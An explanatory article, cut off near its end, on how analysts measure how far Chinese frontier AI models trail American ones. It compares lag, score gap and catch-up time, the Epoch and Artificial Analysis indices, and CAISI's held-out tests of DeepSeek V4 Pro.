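# How far behind is China in frontier AI? Measuring and misjudging the gap

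## What a capability gap between countries is

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. On a combined index of model capability kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. "Frontier" here means the most capable models that companies have released by a given date, unless a passage specifies that unreleased models count too. How far Chinese developers trail the frontier bears on whether Washington should restrict chip sales and whether either country could risk slowing down AI development.

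Published estimates of the gap can look inconsistent because they use different units. In early October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind their American rivals, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at six to seven months, or up to nine if American curbs are effective. The first estimate is a difference between two test scores and the second is a length of time, so both can be true of the same pair of models.

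### Score gap, lag and catch-up time

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, used to compare models. The *score gap* is the difference between two models' results on the same benchmark, in points or per cent. The *lag* is how long ago the leader reached the capability that the follower has now. *Catch-up time* is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls the lag the backward-looking gap and the catch-up time the forward-looking gap.

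The score gap, the lag and the catch-up time are all distances on a chart of test scores over time, with two rising lines, the leader's above the follower's. The score gap is the vertical distance between the lines today. The lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's position today back to the leader's line. The catch-up time is the horizontal distance from the leader's position today forward to the follower's line, which has to be extended into the future by guesswork.

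The measures can give different results, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the leader gains 10 points a year until January and 20 points a year after that, while the follower takes the same path exactly six months later.

| Date | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 95 | 5 points | 6 months |
| July | 110 | 100 | 10 points | 6 months |
| Next January | 120 | 110 | 10 points | 6 months |

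Between January and July the score gap doubles, but the follower's lag in time stays the same. While the leader improves at a steady rate, the score gap equals that rate multiplied by the lag. If progress speeds up and the lag doesn't change, the score gap must grow.

Something like this acceleration has happened. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and calculates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. A follower that stayed the same number of months behind through that change would have seen its deficit in points nearly double, while one with a constant deficit in points would have cut its lag by almost half. A headline about a widening or narrowing gap is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether the gap is measured in time or in points.

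Tests with a maximum score instead make the gap look smaller. Once the leader nears 100 per cent, it has little left to gain, so the score gap shrinks even if the follower improves no faster than before.

Catch-up time depends on the follower's future speed, which nobody can observe. In the invented case, the follower in July needs 10 more points to reach the leader's 110. That takes six months if it keeps retracing the leader's path, or a year if it continues at its old rate of 10 points a year. By the end of that year the leader has reached 130, so the follower is still behind.

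A real example is Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026, which scaling01 estimated to be 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Central estimates, which assume past trends continue, were that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, about 8.6 to 11 months after its launch in April. For someone reading the forecast in mid-July, the remaining wait was about five to eight months. Both ways of counting are defensible, so anyone comparing forecasts has to check which one the forecaster used.

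### The developers and the people who measure them

Five Chinese companies come up repeatedly. DeepSeek jolted world stock markets with its R1 model in January 2025 and previewed a successor, V4, in April 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one well-known index shortly after its release in July, but new American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (ABC News, 2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao and, according to the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst,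 earns more from AI apps than its domestic rivals do.

The main American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok), which some reports now call SpaceXAI.

Several kinds of organisation measure AI capability. Epoch AI publishes the ECI. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes the Intelligence Index, the ranking on which Kimi K3 fell to ninth. LiveBench is a public leaderboard and the basis of the 3 per cent figure. Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, run their own tests. Developers also publish scores for their own models, but these scores deserve suspicion.

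*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment with models. It comes from advanced chips, above all Nvidia's. *Export controls* are legal limits on foreign sales of these chips, the tools for making them, or access to them. The United States uses these controls to hold back Chinese AI.

An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while frontier American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's own service or its partners'. This difference affects how evaluators test the models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American agency CAISI downloaded the model from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, without asking Z.ai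 for anything. It tested American models through cloud services.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from American models (*As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, The Korea Times, 2026). The accusation covers six companies, according to *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026), though analysts do not think distillation is the only reason Chinese models have come so close to American ones.

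### Which models, which date, which abilities

Measuring the capability gap between China and the United States means choosing which models represent each country, which date to count from, and what to test. Each choice can change the result by months.

For each day, Epoch takes the Chinese model with the highest index score so far and finds how long ago the best American model scored no higher. This compares only the best models from each country. Other rules would also be reasonable, such as comparing only open-weight models, comparing only models of similar price, or including models that companies have built but not released. The measured gap depends on which models are compared. In CAISI's results for PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, which was 19 points behind Claude Opus 4.8, 36 behind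 GPT-5.5 and 38 behind Mythos Preview. Assigning models to countries also requires judgement. One edition of Epoch's data lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British, and a later edition lists them as American only.

Chinese models are mostly open and American ones mostly closed, so the gap between the countries is hard to separate from the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI points out that its estimates of the two gaps are similar because they compare largely the same models. It put the gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months on average, or 8 points on the ECI. That figure is usually close to the gap between China and the US, but it doesn't measure that gap directly.

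The measured gap also depends on which date is used for each model. The options include the day its training ends, the day its developer starts using it internally, and the day customers get access. Outsiders rarely learn the first of these. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. The interval was longer for OpenAI's o3, which Epoch's data list as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Any Chinese model matched against o3 is therefore nearly four months further behind if the gap is measured from the earlier date.

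Most analysts measure the gap from release dates because they can verify them. This favours whichever side releases models sooner after building them. scaling01 suspects that American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could add another month to the true lag, but this is a guess. Chinese companies also delay releases. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so the model appeared before anyone could download it.

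The choice of abilities may matter most. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity alone it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which makes the lag a little over four months. The gaps in scores vary far more. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 got 98.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 100, while on PortBench the same two models scored 41.7 and 78. A journalist who saw only the mathematics results would report that China had caught up, despite the large gap on PortBench.

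An index that combines many tests still depends on which tests someone picks and how they weight them. Using the Artificial Analysis index instead of the ECI, scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag as 1.2 to 1.6 months, roughly a third or less of the ECI figure for the same model in the same month. More than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index is on agent tasks (in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools) and short coding problems, both of which Chinese developers do well.

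AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* offers one explanation for why the lag differs so much between abilities, based on conversations with people in Beijing's AI industry in early 2026. They attribute the lag more to the supply chain for training data than to a shortage of talent. An American developer might pay about $10 million for a set of expertly labelled training examples and get one or two months of exclusive use. When that period ends, Chinese developers buy part of the same set for $1–2 million. They use it for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and often start from a base model that DeepSeek has already published. On this account, the lag is the exclusivity period plus the time to buy the data and run the training. It should be short for skills that respond to such data, like using software tools or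 following instructions, and longer for abilities that depend on the expensive early stage of training.

This account is hearsay, as the newsletter acknowledges. The newsletter also notes that the technical documentation for recent Kimi and GLM models describes substantial original engineering, which fits badly with a story about bought answer keys. Still, the account is a useful reminder that a six-month lag need not reflect inferior research, since a delay in getting data or chips can produce the same lag.

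### Two ways to be wrong

Western observers can think China is further behind than it is, or closer. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* admits to some "denial" of the first kind, a feeling that the Chinese models surely cannot be as good as they look, given how much larger American resources are. The second error could have arisen in July 2026, when Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. Someone who saw only those results could have believed the race was level, but the broader index still put the model around five months behind.

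The same person can make both mistakes at once, about different abilities. Suppose someone knew in the summer of 2026 that GLM-5.2 scored almost level with the best American models in mathematics, and that CAISI put the overall gap at six months. They would have thought China much closer than it was in software engineering if they judged by the mathematics result, and further behind in cyberattacks than CAISI's own cyber tests found if they relied on the six-month figure.

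## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Combining many benchmarks keeps a single easy or unusual test from deciding the comparison. Many published estimates of China's lag rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The two indices use different arithmetic, which partly explains why Kimi K3 came out about five months behind on one and under two months behind on the other.

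### How the ECI is built

Evaluators give different tests to different models. They rarely run a 2023 benchmark on a 2026 model, which would get nearly everything right, and a 2023 model would fail most of a 2026 benchmark. A plain average would therefore compare marks from different exams. The ECI avoids this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Models are the test-takers and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with this formula for the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

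$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, *α*, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. The formula predicts a score of 12 per cent for a model with a capability of 130, 50 per cent at 140, 88 per cent at 150 and 98 per cent at 160. The steps from 140 to 150 and from 150 to 160 count equally on the index, though the first adds 38 percentage points to the test score and the second only 10. The index thus corrects for the way easy tests make rivals look closer as their scores approach 100 per cent.

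Epoch fits the index by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions come closest to all the available test results. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable scores, as long as a chain of other models connects their tests. The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

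Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in its scores by drawing a random sample from its list of benchmark results, in which some results appear several times and others not at all, and fitting the whole index again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 90 per cent of each model's scores form its interval. Kimi K3's score is 157.3, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that interval spans about four months of progress. Some intervals are much wider. The one for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 140.5 to 157.8, which is more than a year's progress.

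Old scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. Kimi K2, from July 2025, scored 134.8 in the October 2025 data and 140.6 in the September 2026 data. OpenAI's o3 rose by about three points over the same period, so part of the increase was not specific to Kimi K2. Comparisons are safe only between scores from the same edition.

### The seven-month average

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch averages its daily figures and treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. It leaves out the first model from each country because neither was likely to be at the true frontier.

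The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier. The lag was this long partly because GPT-4 was so far ahead that American rivals also had trouble catching it. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

The daily average also includes the waiting time between Chinese releases. China's lag drops when it releases a better model, then grows by one day each day until the next one. A new Chinese model therefore usually trails the frontier by less than the average lag.

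### DeepSeek-R1: one month, two and a half, or four

R1 shows how much the measured gap depends on the counting rule. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and it has 139.7 points in the September 2026 data (139.3 in the earlier edition). Its score falls between those of two earlier OpenAI models, o1-mini (136.6 points, released on 12 September 2024) and o1 (142.7 points, released on 17 December 2024).

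- **Counting from o1-mini**, the best American model that R1 had overtaken, the lag is 4.3 months.
- **Counting from o1**, the first American model that was already better than R1, the lag is 1.1 months.
- **Dividing the score gap by the trend** gives 2.5 months, because R1 was 3 points behind o1 and the frontier rises by 14 points a year.

All three estimates use the same scores. They differ because the top American score rises in jumps, and no record-holding American model had exactly R1's score. OpenAI passed that score between its September and December releases, so the first two estimates are the outer limits of the gap and the trend calculation is a guess at a point in between.

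Under a strict definition, the lag is one month. Epoch's written rule seems to give the same result, since it measures from the last day the leading American model scored no higher than the Chinese one, which was the day before o1 came out. But Epoch's published minimum is four months, so its published range fits only a count that starts with the release of the model that was overtaken, which is the least favorable to China of the three counts.

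### Chinese models in 2025 and 2026

The September 2026 scores make it possible to apply both counts to later models. Each Chinese model listed here had the highest score of any Chinese model when it came out. "Matched" means the Chinese model scored no more than one point below the American record-holder.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Months since the best US model it matched | Months since the first US model ahead of it | Points behind the US leader |
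|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 144.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 150.9 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
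| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 157.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Kimi K3's two figures match the ends of scaling01's range for that model, but the true uncertainty is larger. If Kimi K3's real score were at the bottom of its interval, the longer count would be 7.1 months instead of 5.3. If it were at the top, the count would be 4.4 months. The American models' scores are uncertain too, though some of the error will affect Chinese and American scores alike.

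Small differences in score can also change the estimated gap substantially. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, scored 1.04 points below Gemini 3 Pro, just outside Epoch's tolerance of one point. Under that rule, its best match was the older GPT-5 Pro, which put it 8.3 months behind. A score 0.04 points higher would have put it 6.9 months behind.

Tom's Hardware reports a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and attributes the figure to Epoch AI. The Epoch study with that figure is about cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry reports that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on a separate Cyber ECI, where it scores as high as the closed frontier did six to seven months earlier. The magazine seems to have mistaken a result about cybersecurity for one about general capability. The mistake is easy to miss because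 the figure happens to be close to the general lag.

### Why open models seem closer than China

Epoch put the lag for open-weight models at three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and four from January to late May 2026. Both figures are shorter than its lag for China. This is odd, because the best open models are now mostly Chinese. Whenever the best open model is Chinese, the best Chinese model must be at least as good, so China's lag could not be longer than that of open models if both were measured in the same way.

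Epoch AI's estimates differ mainly because it did not calculate them in the same way. Its 2026 study of open models counts a statistical tie as catching up, so an open model qualifies if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the refitted versions of the index, even if its central score is lower. If Epoch required a higher central score, the lag would be six months instead of four.

The two figures also cover different periods. The seven-month average for China includes the long wait for a Chinese model as good as GPT-4, while the four-month figure covers only five months of 2026.

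The three-month figure, which covers nearly the same period as the average for China, still needs explaining. Part of the reason is that many of the best open models in 2023 and 2024 came from outside China. When Meta released Llama 2-70B in July 2023, it had 113.6 points, while the best Chinese model in Epoch's data had about 102. A year later, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was still almost four points ahead of the best Chinese model. Ties probably explain much of the rest, if Epoch accepted them in that study too. GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130, so a generous rule for ties would let clearly weaker models count as its equals.

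Epoch itself thinks the four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the index leaves out some of the strongest closed models because their developers have not released them. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. CAISI, which also uses private tests, put the lag at about eight months in May 2026.

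### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of scores on a small set of tests, and it doesn't estimate how difficult each test is. This makes it easier to understand than the ECI, but its scale changes whenever Artificial Analysis replaces a test.

The scores from 2026 show how confusing this can be. In February, GLM-5 scored 50 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53 on an index of ten evaluations, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. By August the index had nine evaluations, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored 60 while Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In November the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, Tom's Hardware reported.

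The later version of the index probably gives lower scores for the same ability. Putting these numbers on one chart would suggest that China went from 3 points behind to 18 in about three months. It would also suggest that Moonshot's newer model was 13 points worse than its old one, which is hard to believe. Tom's Hardware confirms that Artificial Analysis changed its method in the weeks before the report, and that Chinese models fell "slightly further behind" on the benchmarks it added. One of these, Omniscience, measures how often a model is likely to make things up.

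American models improved over the same months, so the change of method cannot account for the whole 18 points. Scoring the August models on the November version would separate the two causes. If Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 were still 3 points apart, nearly all the widening would be real, whereas a 12-point gap would mean that most of it came from the new tests. The new version is not necessarily less fair to China. A model that invents facts is less useful, and an index without a test for this would overrate models from any developer that neglected the problem.

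The 18-point gap is also a poor measure of how far behind China is in time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28 per cent below the leader, which looks much larger than the 3 per cent gap on LiveBench a month earlier. Calculating the lag would require finding when an American model first scored 47 on the same version of the index. Hindustan Times reported such a comparison for GLM-5.2 in June. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17 per cent higher, but a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out only four months earlier. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 was seven to eight months behind.

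Neither index is clearly closer to the truth. The ECI uses more benchmarks and keeps a steadier scale, so it is better for tracking the lag over several years. The Artificial Analysis index focuses on economically useful work, so it may be a better guide for a company choosing a model. But Chinese developers also have more reason to train for its tests because, as Interconnects points out, scores on indices like this one directly affect their share prices.

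### The same measurement for France

The same method can be applied to other countries. France's leading developer is Mistral, whose Medium 3.5 came out on 28 April 2026 and scores 142.5 on the ECI (interval 139.7 to 145.3). The best American record-holder it matched was o1, released 16 months earlier. The first American model clearly ahead of it was Gemini 2.5 Pro, released 13 months before Medium 3.5. Medium 3.5 was 19 points behind the leader at the time, GPT-5.5 Pro, and dividing that gap by the trend rate gives a lag of about 16 months.

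The three counts agree more closely for Mistral than for R1, relative to the length of the lag. A gap between two American releases adds a few months of ambiguity however far behind the follower is, and that matters much more when the lag is a few months than when it is over a year.

Mistral had once been much closer. Its Large 2, released in July 2024, scored 127.5, level with the GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI had released three and a half months earlier and two points above the best Chinese model then available. By the spring of 2026 Mistral was nine to eleven months behind China, depending on whether a Chinese model had to match the score of Mistral's Medium 3.5 or only come within a point of it. Having a capable developer therefore does not guarantee that a country will follow the frontier at a steady distance. In less than two years France fell about a year further behind, while Chinese developers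 kept up with a frontier that had begun to move more than twice as fast.

### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

The lag has shrunk since 2023, but nearly all of the reduction came before February 2025. It fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about four when DeepSeek released R1, and has since fluctuated without a clear trend. Applying Epoch's matching rule to every day in the September 2026 data gives an average of about six months for 2025 and about seven for January to August 2026. That one-month difference means little, because a single model's score is uncertain by about two months of progress in either direction.

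The lag fell during 2026, from an average of almost nine months in the first quarter to between six and seven from April to August, after new models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the British government's AISI also found a decline. AISI put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in mid-2026, though it tested only cyber tasks. These results are consistent with a real narrowing in the spring and summer, but two or three strong releases could produce the same pattern without a lasting change in pace.

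The gap in scores widened while the lag in time shrank, because the frontier sped up. In mid-May 2024, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data was about 4 points and 14 months behind the American leader. Two years later, the best Chinese model was 8 points and about six months behind. The frontier had been rising by only 6 points a year before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

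Models with a similar lag can also differ in how useful they are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rise in revenue. Yet by Epoch's matching rule, R1 was a month closer to the frontier on its release than Kimi K3 was. If the paper is right, Chinese models have become much more useful without getting any closer to the American ones, because a model half a year behind the frontier can now do work that no model could do in early 2025.

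It is harder to judge whether the gap has grown or shrunk since August 2026. The Artificial Analysis scores suggest that the United States has pulled further ahead, but the change of method makes it unclear by how much. A lag of nine months, the upper estimate from Tom's Hardware, would not be new. By Epoch's rule, the lag was more than nine months at the end of March 2026, just before Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus, and less than six months the day after.

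## Government tests on held-out tasks

Many of the benchmarks behind these indices are public, so a developer can train a model on the questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting the model until its scores improve. The scores then overstate how well the model will do on new tasks. A *held-out test* avoids this problem because its owner keeps the tasks private. CAISI and UK AISI both use private and public tests.

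Government tests on held-out tasks can give very different results from developers' own tests. DeepSeek's test results for V4 Pro, released in April 2026, put it about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026), published on 1 May, estimated the gap at eight months.

### Nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks are held-out. One is PortBench, which CAISI built, and the other is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2 test. The puzzles are only "semi-private", because a few outside parties may have seen them.

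| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
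| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice science | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| **Overall rating** | | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

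The scores are percentages. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated its score on the whole set from that.

V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test and within six on both science tests. It was 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, 34 behind on PortBench and 39 behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

### From test scores to eight months

CAISI combines the scores with a simpler form of the item response theory that Epoch uses for the ECI. The probability *p* that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

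$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta)$$

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's ECI formula, but CAISI applies it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. CAISI also leaves out the slope, so its one-parameter model assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose this model because it is simple and predicts results well. The agency fitted it to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five domains equally and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

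The overall ratings are easiest to understand as odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison and only the difference in ability matters. CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. For models A and B with ratings *R*:

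$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = e^{\theta_A-\theta_B} = 10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}$$

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means that its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high as V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The margins of error on the two ratings put the odds ratio between roughly 11 and 18, assuming the errors are independent.

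The same 460-point gap produces a larger difference in success rates on hard tasks than on easy ones. On tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61 per cent of the time, but where V4 Pro succeeds 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99 per cent of the time. Near-equal scores in school mathematics are therefore compatible with a large difference in ability. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference of three percentage points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 amounts to a single problem.

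CAISI converts ratings into months by looking for an older American model at the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The trend lines through the best American and Chinese models are also about eight months apart.

On these ratings, the American lead over V4 Pro in points more than doubled within about two months. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, rated 199 points above V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5, from April, rated another 261 above Opus 4.6.

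### Private tests or harder tests?

V4 Pro scored 96 per cent in mathematics but 44 per cent on PortBench. This is more likely because PortBench is harder, and so better at separating the strongest models from the rest, than because DeepSeek trained V4 Pro to do well on public tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, had almost the same results, with 73 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, the public software test, and 41 per cent on PortBench, against 74 and 44 for V4 Pro. If a drop of this size is a sign of tuning for public tests, OpenAI did as much of it as DeepSeek.

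Wide gaps also appear on public tests. The widest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public in its July report on GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worst on unfamiliar puzzles and on long tasks that require software tools. These are real weaknesses, but the scores don't show that DeepSeek gamed the public tests.

Earlier Chinese models had similar weaknesses. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. In December CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi scored 93 per cent on one mathematics test, against 92 for GPT-5, but solved only 40 per cent of the tasks on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where GPT-5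 solved 74 per cent.

### Objections to CAISI's method

Nobody outside CAISI can check its PortBench results. In May the agency promised a detailed description of the test, but outsiders would still need the tasks to rerun it. This matters less because the gaps are just as wide on two tests that CAISI does not exclusively control: ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a foundation, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

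CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. It is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, greeted its September 2025 results with the words "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI says in its defence that it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. Its evaluation cites no public record of that commitment, so outsiders must take it on trust. The presentation is also less even-handed than the list. One chart shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report beside a selection from CAISI's list. V4 Pro looks level with American models on the first set and trails them on the second.

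Comparison with other estimates is a better defence of CAISI's results. CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.2's lag was six months, shorter than the seven to eight months on the ECI. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) matched the model with Claude Opus 4.6, as CAISI had, but on a separate set of short tasks. Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together, so this is not a fully independent check. Still, the agreement makes bias an unlikely explanation for CAISI's result.

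It is fair to call CAISI's cost comparison narrow, because it included only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. The agency excluded American models that did much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token (a word or part of a word). On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. The price difference is much larger against Claude Opus 4.5, which performed about as well as V4 Pro on AISI's short cyber tasks. Where both solved a task every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. Neither comparison affects the estimate of eight months.

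The test conditions could affect the measured gap. For tasks with many steps, CAISI ran every model in the same basic program for using software tools and capped the number of tokens at 1 million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, counting output in full and input at a discount. The same cap penalises a model that needs many tokens to reach an answer, even if those tokens are cheap, and the same program may suit one model but hold another back. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' and attributes this to such differences.

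CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in its setup. This is good evidence that V4 Pro was running properly. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so the check can't show whether CAISI got the model's best performance on long tasks with tools.

Small details of how a test is run can change scores substantially. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests in its July report, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it, a larger difference than most of those between the leading models on those tests. AISI believes that its own setup slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. When it raised the token limit on its short cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million per task and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models as before.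 Test conditions can therefore still affect the comparison, but AISI's evidence suggests that the effect is modest, at least on short tasks.

The choice and weighting of domains is a more serious limitation. Abstract reasoning and cybersecurity have only one test each among the nine. Because the domains are weighted equally, each of those tests counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. V4 Pro did badly on both, and its cybersecurity score is partly an estimate. Other reasonable weights could give a different lag from the same test results.

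### GLM-5.2 and the change of tests

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported the V4 Pro evaluation as a sign that Chinese models were falling further behind. CAISI's estimate of a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 suggested that they were catching up.

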